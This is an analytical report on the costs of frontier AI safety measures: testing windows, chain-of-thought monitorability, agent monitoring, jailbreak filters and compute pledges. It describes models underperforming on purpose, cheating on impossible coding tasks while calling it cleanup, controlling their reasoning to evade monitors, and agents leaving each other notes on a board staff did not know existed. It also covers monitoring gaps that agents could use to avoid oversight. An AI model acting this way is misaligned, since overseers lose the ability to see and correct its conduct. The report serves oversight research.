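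Access also gives testers no power to stop a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. A fixed minimum testing window would bind a developer more firmly than testers who work there with its permission, if a law or a shared agreement enforced it. Continuous access is probably worth more than a few extra weeks of testing at the end for loss-of-control risks, while for misuse risks it mainly makes those weeks more productive.

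### The cost, and the evidence about rivals

The tests themselves cost a fraction of 1 percent of what a leading developer spends on research computing, but the delay could cost far more. Anthropic's growth in mid-2026 suggests that each week of delay defers roughly $0.4 billion in revenue. Extending a one-week testing window to 20 business days adds three weeks, which would defer up to $1.2 billion per major model, or much less if launch preparations fill the same weeks. The permanent loss would be smaller, about $0.5 billion if rivals took 5 percent of the $0.4 billion a week for half a year. Returning to the six months of testing that GPT-4 received would defer about $10 billion and leave the company selling a model at least two generations behind its rivals' best.

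The evidence that competition caused OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 is *reported*. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Financial Times sources close to the work said the company wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. But the sources were anonymous, OpenAI disputed the charge, and the many articles about the story all rely on the same Financial Times report. METR also got more time with GPT-5 four months later.

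The case is weaker for 2026, when competition's role is only inferred. Testers told Axios that their windows had shrunk, and Axios connected this with the race to market, but Chan blamed the voluntary system. The two explanations are compatible, because the lack of a required minimum lets a developer give testers only three days, and close rivals give it a reason to. A developer without rivals could also give three days, but would lose little by offering a month.

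Nothing in the record links the late and missing safety reports to competition, so they are graded *not shown*. The slow laboratory trials get the same grade because they would take months even without competition, although competition may well have sped up the newer models that came out before the trials finished.

The companies' pledges of embedded access contradict the claim that competition deters this kind of openness. Anthropic committed itself without waiting for others, and OpenAI made its own pledge soon afterwards. Anthropic's documented redactions are evidence that competition has a narrower effect, limiting what evaluators may publish. Neither company has promised a longer testing window at the end of development, which is a separate and more expensive concession. OpenAI's tests can still stop a launch, as they did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

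## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A model that does badly on a hacking test may lack the skill or may be underperforming on purpose. Testers who see only its answers often cannot tell which, but they may be able to tell by reading its chain of thought.

Readable reasoning has cost developers very little so far. Reasoning models write in something close to English because they learned to write from human text, and the writing makes them more capable. But reasoning that nobody can read might one day give the same performance for less money. Keeping the reasoning in text would then be more expensive, though nobody knows by how much. OpenAI has studied a separate cost, the monitorability tax, which is the extra computing power a developer may need when it chooses the easier to monitor of two models that both reason in text.

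### Why models write their plans down

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that send information through a stack of layers each time they produce a token. Each pass allows only a limited number of sequential calculations. To solve a longer problem, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass, as a person does with long division. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The paper has 41 authors, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Hubinger of Anthropic.

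Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they could manage without it. This habit helps overseers but is easier to lose, because a model that does not need the text can leave out the incriminating part. A model that needs the text can hide a plan only by writing in some kind of code.

A model's chain of thought is often frank because reinforcement learning normally scores only the final answer or action. The model is not penalized for writing "Let's hack" before it cheats, and Korbak and colleagues report that models often write such things. Researchers have also learned from chains of thought that a model had recognized it was being tested, or that a software bug had spoiled the result.

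A chain of thought that looks harmless is much weaker evidence than one that reveals misbehavior, because some harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong database, take so little reasoning that there is little to read.

### How the text could stop helping

Training can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. If the grader sees the chain of thought and marks down talk of cheating, the model can score well by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI has committed not to train its frontier models' chains of thought directly. Anthropic has done so by accident more than once. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the grader. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and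 Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood also lists an earlier, smaller error with Opus 4.6 and a miscommunication that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.

The pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may make its reasoning more pleasant too. Even publishing chains of thought could do harm, because a company whose customers read them has a reason to train out anything embarrassing.

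Reasoning may also drift into private shorthand. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever text leads to a correct answer, whether or not a person could follow it, and in earlier experiments language models trained this way moved away from readable English. In samples from the Astra system card, GPT-5.5 shows a mild case, dropping most of its articles and pronouns and writing fragments like "Need solve. Need perhaps no analysis?" These are still easy to read, but nothing in the training requires the reasoning to stay readable.

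The most drastic change would be a model that reasons in internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese, instead of words. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, explains that this denser format can speed up reasoning while making it more opaque. A less extreme design sends information through the same layers several times before the model writes each token, so the model does more of its work between tokens and needs to write down less of its reasoning.

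### What OpenAI did with Astra

Astra is the closest known case of a frontier developer deploying opaque reasoning, though how close is disputed. Two days before its release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used the looping method, also called recurrent depth. According to Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, the method applies to part of the model's architecture. The Information relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

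Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the reporting. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is how far a model can reason before it has to write something down, so Astra would still have to write out most of a long argument. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the alarm about looping rests partly on a misunderstanding of the method. Looping adds computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and it does not suppress the visible reasoning. He says a developer would get the same effect by making the model bigger, as OpenAI did when it went from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol. His argument makes looping less worrying, but it extends the concern to making models bigger, which every developer does.

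Whether or not looping is to blame, most of the decline in monitorability that the Astra system card reports comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, more often empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In some tests, Astra's wording also makes it harder to monitor. On programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, Astra often described its cheat as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described getting around the rule. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate concealment.

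Monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, though in one test this was because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily. Monitors given both actions and reasoning generally did worse.

### The efficiency a developer gives up

The efficiency gain from fully opaque reasoning, or neuralese, is unknown because no developer has shown a frontier model that reasons this way and outperforms models that reason in text. The gain could be small or enormous. In an informal poll of technical AI safety researchers, the median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient as text by the time AI matches people at most intellectual work, though the guesses varied hugely.

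If that guess were right, a developer that stuck to text would need ten times the computing power for the same work, a tax of 900 percent. The hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models would have to spend another $90 billion a year to keep their reasoning readable. Even if the gain were only threefold, the extra cost would be $20 billion a year. A company could not absorb such a cost for long while rivals sold equally good models at a fraction of the price.

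But a gain of that size may still be far off. Astra's reported technique adds some computation inside the network, and a model that can do twice as much before writing does not necessarily cost half as much to run. Researchers have guessed how the process might end but have measured almost nothing about its early stages.

### The monitorability tax

The tax that OpenAI studied applies even if every developer keeps reasoning in text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something of interest about a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI built 13 evaluations that span 24 test environments. In each, one model does a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did.

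The evaluations use three designs. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's environment, such as by adding a hint to the question, and check whether the monitor can detect from the chain of thought that the hint changed the answer. In a process test, experts list the few ways of solving a problem, such as the theorems that would prove a result, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict whether the model did something that researchers can measure directly, such as rigging the tests for its own code.

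OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehavior it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the cheating and clears 90 percent of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, o3 and o4-mini, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking, whose full chains of thought are visible to outsiders. Most could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers. Results were weakest on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is flattering the user.

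Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor, and more reinforcement learning did not seem to make them harder to monitor. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its frontier training runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little, but warned that this might not hold for much larger runs.

A larger network does more computing for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To measure this, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining computing power spanned a hundredfold range, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models with equal scores on standard ability tests. A developer that planned to run a large model at low effort could often run a smaller one at higher effort instead. The smaller model would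 be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computing power.

With invented prices, suppose a large model solves a task with 1,000 tokens of reasoning at $10 per million tokens, and a smaller one needs 6,000 tokens at $2 per million. The large model costs 1 cent per task and the small one 1.2 cents, so the tax is 20 percent. In general it is

tax = (small model's tokens × its price) ÷ (large model's tokens × its price) − 1

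The result is very sensitive to how much longer the smaller model has to reason.

| Tokens the smaller model needs | Cost per task | Monitorability tax |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.8 cents | −20 percent |
| 5,000 | 1.0 cent | 0 |
| 6,000 | 1.2 cents | 20 percent |
| 10,000 | 2.0 cents | 100 percent |

If the hypothetical developer paid a 20 percent tax on everything it ran, it would spend another $2 billion a year. It could instead pay the tax only on the uses where hidden misbehavior would be most dangerous. If those were a tenth of its total use, the tax would be $200 million a year.

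Customers would also wait longer. If both models wrote 100 tokens a second, the answer would take a minute instead of ten seconds. Smaller models usually write faster, which would offset some of the delay, but OpenAI's comparison didn't include waiting time. A monitor would also cost more to run because it would have to read the longer text.

OpenAI sometimes describes the same tradeoff in terms of capability. A developer with extra computing power can let the large model reason for longer, or switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer still. The smaller model was much easier to monitor and only slightly less capable.

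OpenAI trained each model in the study only once, and one of the middle-sized models was well off the trend, perhaps by chance. The study also measured ability on the same kinds of task the models had trained on, and a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The most important limit is that the finding concerns large models at low effort. On tasks where a developer's largest model already reasons at full length, a smaller one may be unable to match it however long it reasons. Customers buy the largest models for these tasks, and overseers most want to read the reasoning behind them.

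Developers may be able to get some of the benefit at lower cost. OpenAI asked models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and found that the new chain of thought often gave the monitor more useful information. The model's answer to the question helped less than the reasoning behind it. The developer pays for this extra step only when it wants a closer look.

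### Whether a model can control what it writes

Longer reasoning helps only if the model cannot shape it to fool the reader. Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported encouraging results from 13 reasoning models tested on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often noticed in their chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

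Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, but control fell as models reasoned for longer and had more reinforcement learning. In one small open-weight model, it fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it only slightly. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a plot, so OpenAI presented the test as an early warning.

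The warning came within months, from the same kind of test. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. When researchers told Astra to think about anything except a trivia question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then answered correctly. It evidently did not need the text to answer that question, so the text would have been no use to the monitor.

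Astra's control also grew during reinforcement learning, reversing the earlier trend. OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant pressure on the chains of thought by grading them, and quite confident that architecture changes are not the cause. The increase coincided with a greater ability to work without writing out any reasoning. British government tests suggest that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold, and Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that this ability is rising exponentially across frontier models.

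OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. Hard tasks therefore still produce visible reasoning, but fewer and fewer tasks count as hard. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

Most of the gap in monitorability between Astra and Sol closes when Astra writes as much as Sol, so OpenAI could probably recover some of the loss by making Astra reason for longer, which would use more tokens per task. Even then, the gap remained in two of the tests. In one of them, which used health questions, other people's opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an explanation that sounded independent of them.

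*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes another approach, which trains a model to include more information about its eventual output in its chain of thought, without specifying which misbehavior a monitor will look for. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, for example by compressing their reasoning or training them against a monitor. If it works on frontier models, it could cut the tax. But it requires deliberately training the chain of thought, which developers have been trying to avoid, and a mistake could teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good to monitors.

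### What developers disclose

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four measurements: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithfully it reflects what drives the model's answers, how well monitors detect misbehavior, and how much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning as well as the model's actions. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reports all four, but at least one has reported each. A company that omits a measurement therefore cannot easily blame technical difficulty.

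OpenAI began publishing controllability results with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Astra card is unusually open about bad news but much less so about design. When Hashim asked for more detail about recurrence, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested a way to check such assurances without disclosing a model's design. Developers would report their models' opaque serial depth, a measure defined by Google DeepMind researchers as a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Outside evaluators would verify the figures. Interviewing staff might be enough, provided that employees could report false claims to the evaluators. Developers would also report on unreleased models at least as capable as the best public models of six months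 earlier, and publish how they intend to trade performance against monitorability.

Redwood also wants experts to test the claims directly by training a model to do a forbidden side task without revealing it in its chain of thought. The easier this is to teach, the less anyone should trust a harmless-looking chain of thought from the same model.

### Whether a shared norm would help

Delaney, Guest and Araujo's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes preserving readable reasoning as a coordination problem, in which each developer may abandon it for fear that a rival will do so first. The paper calls the full cost of preserving it, including any savings forgone by not using opaque designs, the "monitorability tax", and argues that the size of this tax determines what kind of agreement is needed. Voluntary promises might be enough if the tax is low, but if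 it is higher, governments may have to require readable reasoning, and a country that fears losing its industry to others would want an international agreement.

The industry already has a weak version of such a norm. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommended that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer designs that need written reasoning for long problems. It qualified both recommendations with "all else equal", a condition that competing developers will rarely meet, and added that other considerations may override its advice. It does give a useful example of restraint, which is turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable.

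Supporters of a firmer norm think that keeping to it matters symbolically. In their view, companies can trust each other a little more if none ever gives up readability for performance, and the first company to give it up makes it easier for the next to do the same. For this reason, some researchers objected to Astra's reported design even though its effect might be small.

A norm against opaque designs could also backfire. Suppose all developers follow it for three years while acquiring more chips, and then one defects. The others would rush to apply the computing power they had accumulated to opaque designs all at once, and AI abilities might jump much faster than if developers had switched gradually. The danger is greatest if opaque designs are much more efficient, which is also when an agreement is most likely to fail.

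Korbak and colleagues raise a different concern, that a strict promise to leave the chain of thought alone would rule out grading a model's reasoning step by step, which might make the model much better aligned. They think such an improvement is plausible, though far from clear, and would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment.

The Astra case suggests that a norm about architecture alone would be misdirected. If OpenAI is right about the causes, a ban on looped layers would have left Astra about as hard to monitor as it is. A norm about results, such as how much a model can do without writing anything compared with its overall ability, would cover looping, model size and any other cause. It would also let developers experiment with grading the reasoning if they could show that monitors still worked. The worry about a sudden rush is weaker here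 too, since publishing a measurement does not hold back any method. But disclosure alone does not offset what a developer gives up by keeping its model's reasoning readable, and a developer could honestly report worsening results until none of the reasoning was readable.

### How large the cost is, and whether rivals explain the losses

Among models that reason in text, choosing one whose reasoning is easier to read probably has a modest cost. OpenAI found that the loss of ability was small, and an added cost of tens of percent on the most sensitive uses would come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year for a leading developer. Giving up opaque reasoning could cost anywhere from nothing to more than any company could pay.

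Competition probably had some influence on OpenAI's decision to release Astra with less readable reasoning, but this is an inference. OpenAI released the model while still looking for the cause of the decline in readability, when the release was already some weeks late and the race was close. OpenAI says it was confident enough to release Astra because the model follows security and safety restrictions better than Sol did. It has also said it will not accept further losses of readability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations, and it promised details in the following months.

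The role of rivals in the reported use of recurrent depth is *not shown*, because even a monopolist would want a model that costs less to run. An internal document recording that OpenAI had rejected a more readable design because Google or Anthropic was ahead would show that rivals played a role.

The same grade applies to the monitorability tax, since there is no public record of a developer rejecting a smaller, more readable model because of rivals. It also applies to Anthropic's training errors, including the accidental grading of 8 percent of its chains of thought. Haste might have contributed, but the known causes are technical faults and a miscommunication, so the company was probably not seeking a competitive advantage. Secrecy about architecture is easier to connect with competition. Redwood concedes that its reports would reveal some intellectual property, and Anthropic has already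 redacted evidence from METR's report because it might help other developers. Competition is therefore an *inferred* reason why outsiders cannot yet check how much of a frontier model's reasoning is hidden.

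## Computing power for monitoring, filters and safety research

A model's readable reasoning is useful for safety only if it is monitored. A frontier developer's models write far more than its staff could read, so other models have to do the monitoring, using chips that the developer could have used for training or for customers. Filters that screen customers' requests also need chips, as does research on keeping future models safe.

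### Monitoring training and internal use

Until August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, which it describes as internal use of its best models and its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. In the months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents left each other notes on a message board that employees did not know existed, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close tabs on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

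OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers below the human staff in the system that the company announced after the break-in. The small detectors run on every token, a model reviews what they flag, an agent investigates further, and a final automated investigation follows. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since August 7, the day it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose.

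OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 percent to the inference it monitors, but warns that the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output, as opposed to the computing that adjusts its weights. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster. If OpenAI monitored everything a cluster did, the monitors would use 20 parts in 120, or a sixth of the cluster, and less if some of the work was pretraining or needed no monitoring.

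Stages save money because the detectors reuse calculations that the model has already made, while a reviewer has to read the text from scratch. With two stages above the detectors, the overhead is

overhead = d + p × r + q × i

where d is the cost of the detectors, r and i are the costs of a reviewer and an investigator reading a piece of work, and p and q are the shares of the work that reach them. All costs are fractions of what the work itself cost. Suppose that the detectors cost 1 percent, a reviewer 40 percent and an investigator 500 percent. If 20 percent of the work reaches a reviewer and 2 percent reaches an investigator, the overhead is 1 + 8 + 10 = 19 percent. A reviewer that read everything would cost 40 percent before any investigation began.

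In this invented example, the overhead depends mostly on how often the detectors raise an alarm. Halving the alarms would cut it from 19 percent to 10. A developer under pressure to save chips could therefore make its detectors less sensitive without announcing the change, though its monitoring would then catch less. Staff also have to spend time clearing false alarms.

Monitoring can delay a training run. Suppose 70 percent of the computing in a reinforcement learning run goes to the model's attempts at tasks and the rest to adjusting its weights. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing for the attempts, it adds 14 percent to the total. Without spare chips, a 60-day run would then take about 68 days. At the $0.4 billion a week suggested by Anthropic's growth, those eight days would defer nearly $0.5 billion in revenue if nothing else was holding up the launch.

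The 20 percent leaves out the rest of OpenAI's security work that summer. The company isolated risky workloads from the internet and from each other, and reports that this "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The figure also leaves out the savings from monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Avoiding such investigations would therefore pay for very little monitoring, though avoiding another two-week pause in training might pay for a lot.

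### What outside testers found

From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's older monitoring system from inside the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes unusually deep access, including to OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and about a dozen staff. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was already making.

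*AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts the share of traffic eligible for monitoring at 75 to 94 percent for internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or anything stronger. For OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) puts it at 99.2 percent, so most of the uncovered traffic came from other agents. But between May and July, a technical gap caused the monitor to skip about a tenth of the eligible Codex traffic, so it reviewed only roughly 89 percent of Codex traffic. OpenAI's staff had noticed the gap before the testers arrived and fixed it during the testers' visit.

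Constantin also reports that the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the review began. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that it had focused on frontier reinforcement learning, unless a separate system monitored those runs.

The testers also found several flaws that an agent could in principle have used to avoid or disable monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. The published findings do not show that any agent used the flaws.

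Some of these problems had little to do with the price of chips. At an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring the 6 to 25 percent of traffic that was not eligible would have added only 1 to 5 percent to the computing those agents used. The skipped Codex traffic was a fault that staff could repair within weeks. A shortage of chips would most plausibly explain a lack of monitoring during reinforcement learning, because a model makes enormous numbers of attempts in training and monitoring all of them takes a lot of computing.

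### Filters that became cheap

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests. Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defense against universal jailbreaks, are separate, smaller models that check Claude's inputs and outputs for a few dangerous subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the first prototype, which held up through thousands of hours of attacks by hired testers, needed a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a lighter version that did about as well on artificial tests. By Anthropic's figures, it adds 23.7 percent to the computing power needed and refuses about one more harmless query in every 260 (0.38 percent). When Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could break it,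 participants found one universal jailbreak.

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented a system that used less computing than the 2025 version and was harder to break. Anthropic had found two kinds of attack that got past the earlier filters. It first dealt with them using a new classifier that read the request and the answer together, which took about 50% more computing than the 2025 version. Anthropic then put a lighter classifier in front, so that only suspicious conversations reached the new one, and this cut the computing needed by a factor of about five. Adding detectors that read Claude's internal activity, much like those in OpenAI's monitor, cut it by a further factor of about eight.

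Anthropic reports a fortyfold reduction in computing power, measured against a new classifier that uses 1.5 times as much as the 2025 version. Compared with the 2025 version, the reduction is about 27-fold. If the 2025 overhead was 23.7 percent, the new one is about 23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40, or 0.9 percent. The new system refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would, though this doesn't rule out partial successes.

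Few other safety costs have fallen so far so fast, and rivals can benefit because Anthropic published the method. Google DeepMind researchers designed a similar method for hacking requests, but known jailbreaks still worked more than 1 percent of the time.

OpenAI's monitoring overhead probably won't fall 27-fold in the same way, partly because the 20 percent already includes the reduction from using detectors that need little computing power, and partly because the two systems do different jobs. A filter checks a conversation for a few subjects, while a monitor has to judge whether an agent's long series of actions was authorized, and the same command may be routine in one task and sabotage in another.

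### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led the team with Jan Leike, who had described the three alignment taxes six months earlier.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites unnamed sources who said the team never received that much. Quartz, summarizing the same reporting, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a team member, who said the company often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. In April 2026, Tech Brew cited a New Yorker report that the team got around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

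OpenAI's announcement ambiguously promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date". This could mean that the team would have a fifth of the chips OpenAI held in 2023 for the next four years, or that it would gradually use up an amount equal to a fifth of that stock, about 5 percent a year. It almost certainly did not mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would buy later. On the reading most favorable to OpenAI, 5 percent a year, a team that got 1 or 2 percent in its first year received a fifth to two-fifths of what it was due. OpenAI still broke its promise, but by less than headlines comparing 2 percent with 20 suggest.

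Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four-year period. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's broader research, according to Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg.

OpenAI's more recent statements are less specific. Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". In August 2026, when many of OpenAI's workloads had to wait for more secure computing environments, the company moved safety and alignment work first. Giving that work priority in the move helped while chips were scarce, but it did not reserve a share of them for safety. OpenAI also said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, without giving an amount.

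Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 works out to about $18 billion a year. A company with that bill would spend about $3.6 billion a year on safety research if it reserved 20 percent of its computing power, and $180 million to $360 million if it reserved 1 or 2 percent. It would recover some of that money, since alignment research can improve products, as it did with InstructGPT. OpenAI had less reason to expect a quick return from its Superalignment team, which was working on systems that did not exist yet.

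Companies can also cut computing power for safety research more easily than for monitoring or filters. Once a company has decided that a training run may not start without a monitor, it has to set aside chips for the monitor in every run. A research team has to keep asking for chips, and each refusal is a small decision that outsiders don't see. A pledge measured over four years makes refusing easier, because leaders can always say that the team will get its share later.

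### When chips are scarce

All three measures cost more when the developer can't buy extra chips. The table shows how much more for the hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models. It uses Anthropic's ratio of sales to serving costs, and assumes that customers give up all the computing power each measure needs.

| Measure | Extra computing power | Yearly cost if chips are for sale | Yearly sales lost if they are not |
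|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 filters on all use | 23.7 percent | $2.4 billion | About $10 billion |
| 2026 filters on all use | 0.9 percent | $90 million | About $0.5 billion |
| 20 percent monitoring on a fifth of use | 4 percent | $0.4 billion | About $2 billion |

A real developer would take some of the chips from research instead of customers, so the last column is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But it shows why a 24 percent overhead that a company could absorb in a quiet year might be intolerable when customers are already waiting for capacity. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2026 that computing overhead and the refusal rate had made the 2025 filters less practical to deploy.

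Safety measures also differ in when they need chips. A filter needs the most at the busiest hour, because it has to work while the customer waits. OpenAI wants its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something, so it can't put off monitoring until a quiet night either. Research is more flexible, and a company short of chips will be tempted to give its safety researchers whatever is left over, such as idle hours or old machines. The company gives up little by doing this, but the leftover computing power may be useless to researchers who need to study the newest models, which often need the newest chips.

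### How large each cost is, and the part rivals played

Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used for the work it covers. A leading developer that monitored only its riskiest work might pay a few hundred million dollars a year, and one that monitored everything would pay billions. The claim that competition deters such monitoring is *contradicted*, because OpenAI adopted it in August 2026 while its rivals were under no obligation to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI also said that it would not bill customers for the overhead, so it expected to absorb the cost rather than raise its prices above its rivals'. But OpenAI acted just after a public break-in, when being seen to do nothing would also have hurt the company.

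Competition is *not shown* to have played a role in the earlier gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it thought most dangerous, and a company without rivals could have made the same misjudgment. Either haste or ordinary neglect might explain why nobody had fixed the technical faults sooner.

Filters against a few dangerous subjects now add under 1 percent to computing use, and the claim that competition deters companies from using them is also *contradicted*. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when filters still needed much more computing power and no rival had yet done the same. The remaining competitive disadvantage comes from refusals, since a biologist whose harmless question Claude rejects can ask another company's model within seconds. At one refusal in 2,000 requests, the overall loss is small, though refusals probably fall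 mostly on scientists whose work resembles what the filters are meant to detect.

A fifth of a leading developer's computing power would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than any testing program. Several insiders say that OpenAI did not deliver what it had promised, which is fairly strong evidence that it broke its pledge. The evidence about why is much weaker. The insiders complained of refused requests and wrong priorities, but staff at a monopoly could have the same complaints, because a monopolist also has products that earn money sooner than research on superintelligence. Competition is probably part of the explanation, since OpenAI was short of chips and racing to stay ahead, but its role in the broken pledge is *not shown*.

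## Making further training conditional on alignment or interpretability results

A scaling gate forbids a larger or longer training run until specified evidence of safety exists, whereas testing, monitoring and filters let a developer start its next run on schedule. No frontier developer is known to have adopted a complete gate that requires proof of alignment, but OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 because of what its models had done, and its conditions for restarting came close to such a gate.

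### The parts of a gate

A complete gate on further training specifies what triggers it, what evidence is required, what result counts as passing, who judges the evidence and what happens after a failure. For example, a developer could require a smaller trial run on the same tasks before any reinforcement learning run that uses more than twice the computing power of the last one. To pass, the model must make 30,000 monitored attempts without exceeding its permissions. Outside experts check the records, and if they find a violation, the developer must fix the cause and repeat the trial before starting the large run.

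This invented rule permits more violations than it seems to. If n attempts produce no violations, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, which here is one in 10,000. If the monitor catches only 80 percent of violations, the limit rises to one in 8,000. A large run with 10 million attempts could then contain 1,250 violations even after a trial that detected none. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the large run as in the small one.

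A developer can weaken any part of a gate, for example by choosing a vague trigger or judging its own evidence. But some vagueness is hard to avoid. Anthropic explains in its scaling policy that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It therefore asks for a strong argument instead of a score, and concedes that developers may disagree greatly about what makes a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

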